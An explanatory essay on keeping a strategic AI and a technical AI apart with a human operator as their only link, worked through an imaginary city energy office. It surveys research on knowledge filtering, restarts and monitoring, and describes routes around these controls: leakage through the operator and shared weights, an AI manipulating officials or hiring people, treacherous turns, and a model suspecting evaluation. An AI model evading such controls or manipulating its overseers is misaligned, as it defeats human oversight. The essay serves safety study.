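# Human operators as the only link between separate strategic and technical AI systems

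## What does it mean for a person to be the only link between two AI systems?

In a human-only link, two powerful AI systems exchange no information directly, and a person carries everything that passes between them. One system is good at strategy, the other at science or engineering. The arrangement belongs to a group of proposals in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. These proposals limit what each system can do instead of relying on its good behaviour, on the assumption that the systems are very capable and that nobody can fully read what goes on inside them. The reasoning for a human-only link is that an unintended catastrophe would probably require both kinds of ability, which could be combined only through a person who can refuse.

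The *strategic system* is an AI that plans well in a world of people and institutions. It can predict how a council, a company or a voter will react to a proposal, and the same knowledge gives it some power to persuade them. The *technical system* is an AI that does science or engineering well and whose developers try to keep it from learning about people, politics and its own situation. Both are *restricted systems*, meaning that each works in one domain, either because it lacks knowledge of others or because filters stop it from using that knowledge. The *operator* is the person who carries questions and answers between them and decides what to do with the results. Most of the operator's work is the *integration step*, turning one system's output into a task for the other or combining both outputs into a plan or product. The operator is the *sole link* if nothing passes between the two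 systems by any other route, such as a shared memory or a program that forwards messages.

### One cycle in a city energy office

An imaginary city struggles to meet demand for electricity on hot evenings. Its energy office runs a strategic system that advises on energy policy and a technical system that designs control software for the power grid. The systems run on separate machines, and one official works with both.

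The official starts by asking the strategic system how the city could lower the evening peak without losing public support. The system replies with a memo describing a voluntary scheme in which households let the utility postpone their water heating or car charging in return for money off their bills. According to the memo, about 40,000 households would join with one device each, and they would accept a postponement on two evenings a week. One page covers a patients' group that would fight the scheme if it affected home medical equipment, and another explains why the council should vote before the autumn election.

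The official reads all of this and passes on very little of it. The election and the patients' group are irrelevant to the technical system's task, so the official writes a specification without them. The specification covers 40,000 devices, which draw an average of 1.75 kilowatts each according to the utility's meters. The software may switch off each device on at most two evenings in seven, and may never switch off those on an attached list. The load must fall by 30 megawatts every evening. Writing this specification took some judgement. The official turned residents' patience into a hard limit and the patients' group into a list of device numbers, and had to choose the 30-megawatt figure, which was not in the memo.

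The technical system returns a control program, simulation results and the finding that the target cannot be met. All the devices together draw 70 megawatts. If each is available two evenings in seven, an average evening yields only 20 megawatts. Three evenings in seven would yield 30.

The official again has to rewrite this before taking it back to the strategic system. The official leaves out the code and simulation data and asks only how many households would leave the scheme if the limit rose to three evenings a week. The system forecasts one in ten. The remaining 36,000 devices, at three evenings in seven, would give 27 megawatts. Neither system had the figures to calculate this, so the official does it, decides that 27 megawatts is enough, and sends the technical system a revised specification. The official then combines the new program and the policy memo into one plan for the council,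 with a request to test the software in a single district first.

In this cycle the official reads nearly everything and rewrites whatever passes between the two systems. The official also decides what target to set, how much of the memo to withhold, whether seven more megawatts justify a third evening, and whether to use the software on a real grid. Little is at stake here beyond cold water and perhaps a local blackout, but the structure would be the same if the technical system designed something far more dangerous.

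### Integrating and approving

Suppose the office buys a program to do this rewriting. The program reads the memo, writes the specification, sends it to the technical system, returns the results to the strategic system, and repeats the exchange until the plan is coherent. The official then sees a finished plan and a button to approve it.

People might describe both versions of the office as having a "human in the loop", but in the second version the program links the two systems. The official acts only after each system has received material from the other, so the sole-link condition has failed even though nothing reaches the council without a human signature. If an official who integrates does nothing, the two systems stay apart, whereas the joined plan already exists before an official who only approves does anything. The finished plan may not even show the trade between a third evening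 and seven megawatts, because the program settled it several exchanges earlier.

But being the only link does not by itself make someone an integrator. An official who pastes the whole memo into the technical system and the whole reply back is still the only link, but adds only delay. Some offices fall in between, with software drafting the specification and the official editing it. How much that official integrates depends on how much of the draft they would notice and change.

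Integration is skilled work. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) treated two parts of it as specialities and assigned both to software: breaking a task into narrower ones and translating results for a human reader.

### Where the idea came from

That report is the most detailed early source on building powerful AI out of restricted parts. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, wrote it after a talk in December 2014 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. He deliberately assumed a hard case in which AI systems can improve AI systems rapidly and repeatedly, their contents are opaque, and commercial and other pressures guarantee that people will use them. He also assumed that no full solution is ready for controlling superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals with far more than human ability. Drexler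 wanted interim measures that would give people more time and perhaps let them use superintelligent problem-solvers on the control problem itself.

His first measure separates the ability to learn from what a system has learned. Drexler writes AI improvement as an operation with three inputs:

Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI so that the result scores better on the metric. If the metric rewards performance on a wide range of tasks, the result is a smarter system. Drexler instead applies the initial AI to itself, with a metric that rewards the smallest system that can still pass the tasks:

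Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the length of the shortest complete description of a thing. The tasks test what the new system can do after it has studied a suitable curriculum, so it has to keep the capacity to learn. Facts only add length, and a teacher can put them back later, so the rewriting tends to drop them. Vocabulary is his clearest example. Infants show that a learner can start without it, and no amount of reasoning would let a system guess the contents of a Chinese dictionary. The rewriting also tends to drop specific plans for acting in the outside world, because they have to contain particular facts about it.

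Drexler answers the objection that a hostile system could hide a plan inside parts that the tasks require. He argues that the rewriting would build new, compact structures to do the same job, and that nobody needs to understand a needlessly complicated structure to discard it. This holds only if, as he openly assumes, the capacity for rapid self-improvement comes before dangerous agency, or developers can at least return to an earlier, harmless version and start again from there. Without that assumption, his reply looks weak because the untrusted system would itself be doing the rewriting.

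The second measure, knowledge metering, controls what each specialist learns. Developers copy the nearly empty learner several times and teach each copy an audited curriculum for one speciality. They may be unable to read the resulting system, but they know what went into it. Drexler imagines superintelligent systems that prove theorems or design hypersonic aircraft but have no knowledge of language or politics. He admits that limiting what a system is taught is not the same as limiting what it can infer, and that when the system is taught informal knowledge about the world, how much it can infer may be extraordinarily hard to judge. This difficulty would arise at once with the city's technical system, since electricity records show when people get up, cook and go to bed.

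Under a checkpoint/restart rule, every task begins from the same saved state, so a specialist retains nothing from earlier tasks. Drexler also allows a looser version, in which specialists can look up finished products, such as theorems or circuit designs, stored in a standard form in a catalogue. He adds that developers could remove a specialist's ability to learn by compressing it a second time after its training. In the energy office, a strict restart rule would leave the technical system with no trace of the first specification when it received the revised one. Only the official, and perhaps the strategic system, would have any memory of the project's earlier stages.

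Narrow specialists solve only parts of problems, so the last step is to combine the specialists. The appendix to the report describes how to do this for engineering. A user talks to what Drexler calls a "chat-and-sketch-bot", which can use the user's language and the vocabulary of one branch of engineering. It produces annotated diagrams and tables of requirements, which a specification generator turns into a formal, essentially physical description of the task. Design generators propose solutions, evaluators score them using simulations, and a curator stores the good ones. An explanation generator then translates physical descriptions into something the chat-and-sketch-bot can present to the user. Because the interfaces between the parts are fixed, a specialist receives and returns mathematical expressions or engineering specifications, never ordinary conversation.

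A request in this design goes through two layers of software before it reaches any engineering specialist. The official in the energy office does by hand what the chat-and-sketch-bot, the specification generator and the explanation generator do for Drexler's user. In that respect, a human-only link is a stricter and slower variant of his scheme. His example also contains no strategic system. Its specialists design things or help people say what they want designed. Adding a system that is useful entirely because of its knowledge of people and institutions brings back much of what knowledge metering was meant to keep out.

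Drexler argues that restricting the parts does not make the whole safe. He lists engineering teams, market economies and the brain as cases where narrow components add up to very broad abilities, and points out that safe components could likewise add up to a risky system. The techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, he writes, since someone could combine specialists into a system whose abilities are effectively unconstrained. Even a system that follows the engineering template exactly might be dangerous, because reasoning from ends to means forms a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning.

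If Drexler is right, testing the strategic system and the technical system separately reveals little about the pair. Combining them is then the step that needs control, which is the best reason for wanting a person to do it. Drexler's design gives no evidence on whether a person does this well, since no person does the combining in it. He also left open which control measures fail independently of one another and which share a weakness. The Future of Humanity Institute, in its short notice of the report, likewise treated the range of safe applications as an open question.

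### AI services and STEM AI

Four years later, Drexler (2019) extended the modular picture to AI as a whole in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In his model of "comprehensive AI services", general intelligence is a large and growing collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, with no need for a single agent that does everything. He still thought that tight bounds on knowledge could serve safety, but he now stressed that some tasks need broad and integrated knowledge of the human world. His main example is machine translation, which requires knowledge of sport, human motives and cultural references but is still a narrow task, with text going in and text coming out. Training for that one task restricts what the system does, so its knowledge doesn't have to be limited. He also expected developers to let the training of neighbouring specialists overlap, drawing soft boundaries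 for efficiency and not to limit what any part can do.

The strategic system's developers can withhold knowledge of engineering from it, but not knowledge of people, because an adviser on energy policy that knows nothing about residents is useless. The comparison with translation is only partly reassuring, because advice is meant to change what its reader does, whereas a translation reproduces what somebody else has said.

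A 2020 proposal called STEM AI keeps only the technical half. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a model computes, to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. A model with no representation of human beings is much less able to trick them. The restriction may not hold, though, since a model limited to technical problems could still build a second model without that limit. The restriction also makes the system considerably less useful. It might fold proteins or design nanotechnology, but it could not help with the safety of other AI systems, because that work involves thinking about people. Pairing it with a strategic system would recover some of the lost usefulness, but would mean running an AI that models humans.

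Like the human-only link, these schemes favor AI that answers questions or performs set tasks over AI that acts on its own. Competition may erode this preference.

### Missing knowledge and filters

Distillation and STEM AI restrict a system by leaving knowledge out of it. AI companies today restrict some of their most capable models the other way, by leaving the knowledge in and putting a filter around it. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology so that anyone can use it. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

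The safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for certain requests and outputs. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block most biology research and tasks such as writing software exploits. A different Claude model then answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

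The owner of such a filter can change what it blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched an earlier version, Fable 5, with nearly all biology questions blocked, knowing that many harmless requests would fall inside the safety margin. In August it rewrote the rules that define the classifier's scope, retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85%. Users could then get much more biology out of Fable 5, although the model's knowledge of biology had not changed. Developers could not loosen a system of Drexler's kind so quickly, because they would first have to train it on the missing subject.

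Anthropic built these filters to stop people from using the model to make weapons or break into computers. The technical system in a human-linked pair needs a different kind of restriction, because it should have no working picture of people or of its own situation. Filters that check requests and outputs do little to limit what a model works out in between. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 show how far a filtered general model can be from that ideal. The same model that finished a black hole calculation physicists had abandoned as too laborious also said it suspected it was being evaluated, and Help Net Security reports that it did so more often than any other recent Claude model. If the city added a filter against politics to such a model and had it design grid software, its outputs would be technical, but it could still reason about people and its own situation.

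The city could build both systems from one model by putting a filter against engineering on one copy and a filter against politics on the other. The copies would fit the definitions of a strategic and a technical system, but each would already contain the knowledge the official is supposed to ration.

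## Why might a human link prevent a catastrophe that no person intended?

If the energy official had refused to turn the policy memo into a specification, the technical system would have designed nothing for the scheme. The case for a human-only link is that the same refusal could stop a far more dangerous project. This argument concerns *autonomous failure*, which is serious harm that AI systems cause without any person intending it. *Misuse*, in which a person uses AI to cause harm intentionally, is a separate problem.

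In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. An autonomous failure becomes a catastrophe only if there is both a plan that works among people and the technical means to carry it out.
2. The strategic system can supply the plan but not the means, and the technical system can supply the means but not the plan.
3. Only the operator can join the two.
4. The operator will not knowingly join them into something catastrophic.
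5. Therefore no catastrophe happens without a human choice.

If the argument holds, even a hostile planner could not carry out its plan, and a hostile designer could design a weapon but not work out how to get anyone to build it.

The difficulty is with the word "knowingly". Premises 1 to 4 allow an official to combine a plan and a design without seeing what they do together, and so to cause a catastrophe without choosing one. The important conclusion, that a catastrophe requires somebody to choose it deliberately, follows only if the operator also recognises any harmful combination before approving it.

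### Six conditions

Spelled out in full, the argument needs six things to be true.

- Both systems needed: neither system can bring about a catastrophe without the other.
- No other path: nothing passes between the two systems except through the operator.
- Understanding: the operator can tell what the combined product would do.
- Independence: neither system can steer the operator's decisions.
- Good faith: the operator does not want to cause serious harm.
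- Permanence: the operator keeps this role as the systems improve and the work speeds up.

Understanding, independence and good faith together close the gap left by the word "knowingly". Permanence matters because these other conditions have to hold for as long as the systems run. An office that meets them all in its first year is unprotected in its fifth if a program has taken over the rewriting by then.

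The assumption that a catastrophe requires both systems should be tested first. If one system could cause a catastrophe alone, even a perfect operator between the two may not prevent it.

### Why each system might be harmless alone

Suppose the technical system has acquired a harmful goal and designed a machine that would serve it. People would still have to build and pay for the machine without noticing its purpose, and arranging that takes knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, point out that breaking into secure systems, hiding intentions and manipulating people are much easier with a good psychological model of humans, because it can be used to predict which mistakes people are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook.

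They also discuss ordinary software bugs. Developers might try to build a system for one limited task and accidentally build one that pursues some objective without limit. An objective about abstract puzzles would then be better than one about human preferences. Their toy example is a flipped sign. A system that has learned in detail what people value, but has a minus where the plus should be, would aim at the opposite. A system without that knowledge could still do damage as a side effect, but it could not aim at the worst outcomes.

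The strategic system cannot develop new technology, so its plans have to rely on existing weapons, laboratories and money, most of which governments already monitor to some degree.

The best support for needing both comes from *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His team examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, leaving aside whether it would try. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

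Two routes remained possible, and both required more than biology or chemistry. A combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, but the AI would have to spread it around the world quickly and then reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, much more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the planet uninhabitable, but only if international monitors failed to stop their production.

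Vermeer writes that such an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed. The team concluded that an attempt without all four would fail. The list fits premise 1 well, because persuasion and concealment are strategic skills, while running chemical plants and surviving without human maintenance are mostly technical ones. Vermeer also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, although someone might unintentionally build an AI that has all four.

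But the team deliberately excluded outcomes short of extinction, such as a global catastrophe or the collapse of society, which a human link is also supposed to prevent.

### A strategist with existing technology

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objects to the narrow definition. It argues that those who seize power by force seldom do it by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in every 7,800 inhabitants. An AI that had gained control of a population could wipe it out later, by any means and at any speed. The Observatory suggests that an AI might gain control partly by spreading stories that people believe, or by stealing money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to hire whomever it needed.

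The Rotterdam figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The Dutch surrendered after a fairly small number of deaths because everyone could see that the army already in their country could bomb the next city and might kill many more people. A strategic system has no army or air force, so it would have to influence the people who command one.

An AI might be able to cause a catastrophe with existing weapons, however. According to the Observatory, RAND's full report describes a serious risk that AI could use deception and disinformation to influence the people with authority over nuclear weapons. This would require no new science, because the warheads already exist and the AI would only need to know how a few officials think and whom they trust. RAND left the scenario out of its extinction risks because it judged that humanity would probably survive a single nuclear winter. It would still be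 a catastrophe, and a technical system would have played no part in it.

The two organisations also disagree about how much of the technical work an AI could hand to people. RAND thought that an AI would need generally capable robots to carry out a pathogen attack. The Observatory replies that an AI could hire or persuade humans to do this. If that is right, the strategic system could obtain some of the technical means it lacks under premise 2 by paying or persuading people. It is less likely to obtain means that no human specialist has yet worked out in this way, and for those it would still need a partner.

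Whether a catastrophe requires both systems therefore depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Extinction plausibly requires both. For a nuclear war or a seizure of power, a strategic system that could influence the right people might need nothing from the technical one. In that case, an operator who carefully controls what passes between the two systems would not be controlling the dangerous output. In the energy office, the official could put the policy memo before the council without ever consulting the technical system.

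The official is still an obstacle, though for a different reason. The office's strategic system has no bank account and no contact with the council, so it can influence people only through what the official reads and acts on. Any protection then comes from the official's ability to recognise and resist bad advice. This is the independence condition, and it would have to matter more than it did in the original argument.

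### Dangerous designs with no plan behind them

A technical system can do damage by mistake, without any strategy. The city's scheme is meant to take 27 megawatts off the evening peak. If the control program switched all the postponed devices back on in the same second, at least 27 megawatts of demand would return, perhaps enough to black out part of the city without anyone having planned it.

Under Premise 1, a catastrophe needs a plan because people would otherwise notice the danger and stop it. This is reasonable for harm that develops slowly and visibly, but a design that fails faster than anyone can respond, or that spreads by itself, could cause a catastrophe without a plan.

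Self-replicating machines are the usual example. Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, warns that an AI with very strong engineering ability might design microscopic machines that copy themselves and could spread out of control by accident. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most human intellectual work.) Lee proposes that no machine should copy its own replication instructions. Each would have to download them from a machine at a higher level. An operator could insist on this rule, but only after learning enough about the design to know it was needed.

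The RAND team examined three familiar threats but not self-replicating machines, so Vermeer's claim that extinction could not happen by accident does not rule out an accident involving them. Such machines are speculative, and most engineering errors have only local effects, such as a blackout. The risk of a catastrophic accident is concentrated in designs that can multiply, such as organisms, some kinds of software and Lee's machines. The official's request to test the grid program in one district first is a good precaution against ordinary errors, but it is normal engineering practice and would be just as useful if the city had no strategic system. Even a small trial might cause a catastrophe if the thing being tested can spread after a single release.

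Lee is mainly interested in whether AI will become superhuman at engineering and strategy at the same time. Developers can evaluate an engineering design fairly easily, but to evaluate long-term judgement they have to let a system make a decision and wait years for the outcome. Evolution also improved human judgement over hundreds of thousands of years, while hardly selecting for the ability to design a jumbo jet. So the first AGI might be brilliant at engineering and mediocre at strategy. This might help anyone who wants a technical system without strategic ability, but Lee sees two problems. Such a system might build a successor with better strategy and worse intentions. And if it could engineer self-replicating machines, it might need only a chatbot's strategic skill to take over.

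In a comment on the post, Seth Herd objects that people get much of their wisdom from stories of what others tried, and that an AI can study the same stories. Lee agrees, but doubts that studying them makes an unwise reader much wiser, because people mostly pass on stories that are surprising or that confirm their beliefs.

Herd's objection is weak when developers have kept human history out of the technical system's training. Lee's point about chatbots is harder to answer, because a system that is better at engineering needs less strategic skill to go with it. A general model behind a filter, like the two copies the city might use, also already knows at least as much about people as a chatbot does.

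### Whether engineering teaches planning

Drexler's continuum from circuit design to strategic planning raises a related worry. To design an aircraft, a system has to divide a goal into smaller goals, order them, allocate resources and prepare for problems. A political campaign requires the same skills, plus many facts about people. Even a goal that has nothing to do with people can make it useful to control things that people own. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a machine attempting to play perfect chess might try to convert the resources of the universe into computers.

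If hard engineering does teach planning in general, the technical system is harmless only while it lacks the facts it would need to use that skill outside engineering. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even abstract tasks reveal something about the people who set them. For example, the city's limit of two evenings in seven reveals something about residents' patience.

### Garrabrant and Shah on AI that does not model people

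In February 2021, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind discussed how much safety this missing knowledge could provide. Garrabrant said that it might be possible to train an AI to do advanced science without a model of people, that such an AI might be substantially easier to align with its developers' intentions, and that it might be enough to get humanity safely past the dangers of advanced AI. Garrabrant gave the second claim a moderate probability and the third a small one, but thought the combination likely enough to deserve far more attention than it was getting.

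The main reason concerned inspection. Garrabrant thought that after perhaps 20 years of serious work, researchers might be able to look inside a system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. But Garrabrant saw no hope of telling whether it was modeling people to help them or to manipulate them. If that is right, developers could enforce a ban on all thinking about people, but not a ban on manipulation alone.

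Shah agreed that systems close to manipulation are harder to oversee, but was much more optimistic about oversight in general. In Shah's view, how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on how developers train it. For example, physics requires little knowledge of people, while marketing requires a lot.

During the conversation Shah came to accept that training matters too. Developers can judge a system only by its answers, or they can also judge how it reached them. Judging the reasoning brings in human ideas of good reasoning, and the system may learn about people from them. Shah guessed that this could multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only about 1% to that in a marketing system. Shah openly made up the tenfold figure, but it illustrates that this kind of supervision has the largest downside for systems that know the least about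 people.

Leaving the supervision out carries a different risk, because a system that has to develop its own way of reasoning, through something like evolution, may reason in ways no one understands. The two researchers agreed that this danger and the danger of manipulation differ in kind, so nobody can simply add them up and compare. They also agreed that an approach based only on science would probably not work. Shah cited AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as proof that an AI can do some superhuman science without modelling people, but expected general scientific reasoning to be far easier to learn from humans.

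They disagreed mostly about the alternative. Shah thought training with human feedback and careful oversight had a good chance of reducing the risk, and was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Garrabrant had no plan that seemed likely to work, and so wanted people to investigate a neglected one whose risks were still poorly understood.

Shah also thought that the protection would weaken as systems improved. An AI somewhat smarter than people, but ignorant of them, could hardly carry out a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to betray people. A vastly smarter AI with goals of its own might want more resources, start learning about the outside world to get them, and soon know a great deal about people. Garrabrant accepted that nobody should rely on this approach forever. One listener suggested that a system able to reason about agents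 in general might attack whoever was running it without first learning about humans. Garrabrant thought this kind of reasoning less frightening than a model of humans, but was unsure whether a very powerful system could do without it, and many plans of this kind fail if it can't.

The conversation gives some support to building the technical system and almost none to adding the strategic one. A ban on thinking about people would rule out a strategic system. Shah, who was willing to let AI model people under supervision, still wanted developers to favour physics and engineering over sales and marketing, and political strategy is much closer to marketing. The reason to add a strategic system anyway is that it would be useful. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it isn't obvious how anyone would use a superhuman theorem prover to bring about a better future.

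### Autonomy as a separate ingredient

Dividing the danger into strategy and technology leaves out who acts. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) instead divides it into autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the most acute risks come from systems high in all three, and that governments should prevent companies from building them.

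Systems with only one of these properties are the easiest to manage. A bidding program in an auction is autonomous but neither broad nor very capable, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and managing them will take major effort. Developers of systems with all three would face strict liability, so they would be responsible for harm even without proof of fault. They could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or by giving strong enough guarantees that it was safe and controllable.

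Under this scheme, the energy office's strategic system is highly capable and fairly general, since advice about people can touch on almost anything. The technical system is capable but narrower. Combining them makes the whole more general, which Aguirre doesn't object to in itself. The essay recommends building large systems out of limited components, as long as people can follow what the components do and make the important decisions themselves. Here the official makes those decisions, so the pair lacks autonomy. If the office bought a program to run the whole exchange and carry out the plan, it would add autonomy, the third property, without changing either system.

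A human link could be worth having even if one of the systems were dangerous alone. A strategic system that could start a war through persuasion can't do so until someone acts on what it writes. This is a better argument for the operator than the claim that each system has only half of what a catastrophe requires, but it means the operator has to control every action that follows from either system's output, as well as what passes between the systems.

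Aguirre's scheme makes an exception for expert virology systems, which should probably face stricter regulation even if they are narrow and passive, because their subject is so dangerous. Aguirre also warns that pushing one of the three properties very far tends to increase the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. The suggested remedies are to train systems with a limited ability to plan, or to build systems that only answer questions and avoid those about what to do. Either might suit the technical system, though its engineering would suffer somewhat. The city could not use them on its strategic system, because it bought that system to plan and recommend action.

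## Can the two systems be kept apart if a person carries information between them?

An operator can control what passes between two systems only if information has no other route between them. In the energy office, the two systems run on separate machines, but information can still bypass the official in at least five ways.

- Shared weights or training data: weights are the numbers a model learns in training. If the city builds both systems from one model, each copy starts out knowing what the other knows. The same happens more slowly if a developer trains next year's technical system on an archive that includes the policy memos.
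- Shared files and memory: both systems may be able to read the same project folder, calendar or activity log.
- Web access: if the city publishes its plan for the council and the technical system can search the web, it can read about the patients' group that the official left out of the specification. If both systems can post online, they can leave each other messages.
- Other staff: a technician who maintains both machines, or a colleague covering the official's holiday, can paste material across without knowing that anyone meant to withhold it.
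- People hired by a system: a strategic system with a budget could order a design from an engineering firm, which might use a technical AI of its own.

The city can close most of these paths with ordinary precautions, such as separate accounts, no spending power and a short list of people with access. Cutting off the web has a bigger drawback, because a design system works better when it can look things up. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on inspecting models, warns that a model trained without a dangerous ability may still acquire it through online search. Access rules cannot close the path through shared weights, because it exists before the city installs anything.

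### What the systems learn in ten cycles

Even if the city closes all five paths, information can still pass between the systems through the official. A specification has to describe the part of the world the technical system is designing for. Every answer then shows the strategic system what is technically possible. The cup final, the break-in and the storm below, invented like the rest of the example, each give the official a sensible reason to pass something on.

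| Cycle | What the official adds to the specification | What the official takes back to the strategic system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 devices, a limit of three evenings in seven, a list of exempt devices | Software can take 27 megawatts off the peak |
| 2 | Meter readings from the trial district | Software can forecast each street's demand a day ahead |
| 3 | Dates when every device must stay on, after complaints about a cup final | The city needs other reserves on those dates |
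| 4 | The share of households in each district that override the software | The scheme can reach its target without the least cooperative districts |
| 5 | A rule that all twelve districts take equal cuts | Equal cuts cost three megawatts |
| 6 | A requirement to reject false commands, after an attempted break-in | Some kinds of false command would still get through, and which |
| 7 | A ranking of hospitals, pumping stations and other sites to protect in a shortage | How long each site can run without the grid |
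| 8 | The order in which crews restored power after a storm | Four substations determine how fast the city recovers |
| 9 | The payments at which households would accept a fourth evening | The cheapest mix of payments and batteries |
| 10 | Two reviewers' reasons for rejecting the last version | A version that meets their objections |

Although the official never passes on the policy memo, a technical system that retained all ten cycles would have learned when residents sleep, which football match they care about, which districts cooperate and that somebody has attacked the grid. It would also have learned that two people check its work and what they object to, which is information about its own situation that the developers tried to withhold. Some of this information emerges only when cycles are combined. For example, the exempt devices appear only as numbers in cycle 1, but meter readings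 could show that some of them run all night, every night. A system that also had the information about hospitals from cycle 7 might infer that these homes contain medical equipment.

The strategic system receives the more dangerous information. By cycle 8, this includes which false commands would work and which four substations to disable to keep the city dark. The system still couldn't write the control software, but it now has the technical means to attack the grid. The official had good reason to pass these answers on, because the council can't pay to protect the four substations without knowing which ones they are.

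### Restarting from a fixed state

Drexler anticipated the leak into the technical system. He notes that tasks in some fields carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world, and his restart rule is meant to keep that information from accumulating. If the technical system were restarted before cycle 10, it would have no record of the trial readings or the break-in.

But the tenth program must still respect the exempt list, the protected dates, the equal cuts and the ranking of hospitals. The official must either put all of these into the tenth specification, where the system can read them together, or leave some out and get a worse program. A restart therefore removes only information that the current task doesn't need. The system also loses its experience, so it may repeat a mistake it corrected during the trial unless the official remembers to warn it.

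Drexler's looser rule, which allows a catalogue of finished designs, recovers some of this. He suggests storing each design in a general form with adjustable parameters, which reduces the information it contains and makes it easier to reuse. The office could keep the scheduling method from cycle 3 without the dates. This suits pure engineering, such as a better way to stagger when devices come back on, but somebody has to separate the method from the facts about the city.

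Restarting the strategic system would do much more harm. Whether the council will accept a fourth evening depends partly on how it reacted to the third, and the system would advise poorly without a record of that reaction. The official could supply a summary each time, but would then choose which history the system receives and would probably include the technical findings that mattered most. Nobody can restart the official, who remembers all ten cycles and will write the eleventh specification with them in mind.

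### How well filtering holds

Restarting a model doesn't remove what it already knew in the state it returns to, so it matters how well developers can limit that knowledge. They can try to remove it from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, but the evidence favours filtering the training data so that the model never learns it.

The largest open test is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and tried to keep out biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter searched every document for terms from a blocklist and dropped about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a small classifier late in training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had caught. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests,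 but they scored near chance on the harder form of the biology test, in which the model could not compare the possible answers.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models withstood 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a lot in absolute terms. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the research dataset they used and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

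In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was only about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses.

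A third experiment is less encouraging about filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needs before it predicts medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. At about one billion parameters, the model needed only 100,000 tokens. When they also pushed the model away from medical text at regular intervals during training, it needed 2.1 million, about 20 times as many. The gap between 100,000 and 300 million is probably due largely to the different tests, because predicting the wording of medical articles is easier than answering specialist questions about pathogens. But the lower figure is still a concern for an office that plans to retrain its technical system on its own records, since 100,000 tokens is roughly 75,000 words, or ten specifications of 7,500 words each.

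### When the operator supplies what the filter removed

An operator can give a filtered model the information it lacks by putting it in the prompt, which is simpler than training the model further. O'Brien and colleagues also tested this, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the summary. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, which shows that they could use facts they were given even though they hadn't learned them in training.

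A second safeguard, circuit breaking, did prevent this. It retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen topic. It also complemented filtering against several other attacks, but no combination stopped an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the text.

The researchers deliberately made the open-book test easy by asking for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the summary at hand. The result therefore shows that a filtered model can read the summary, but leaves untested whether it can use a page of unfamiliar biology to produce a new design. A stronger model could presumably do more with the same page. Rathi and Radford also suggest that a capable enough model might learn a missing skill from a few examples in its prompt.

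Filtering therefore protects the pair only until the operator's next specification. If the technical system knows nothing about residents and the official describes them, it can reason about them for the rest of that task. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use this property by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database and opening it only to trusted users. The official in the energy office similarly decides which facts the technical system receives, and doing this well requires knowing in advance what the system could do with each one. Circuit breaking is little help, because a system that can't process information about households can't design a scheme for them.

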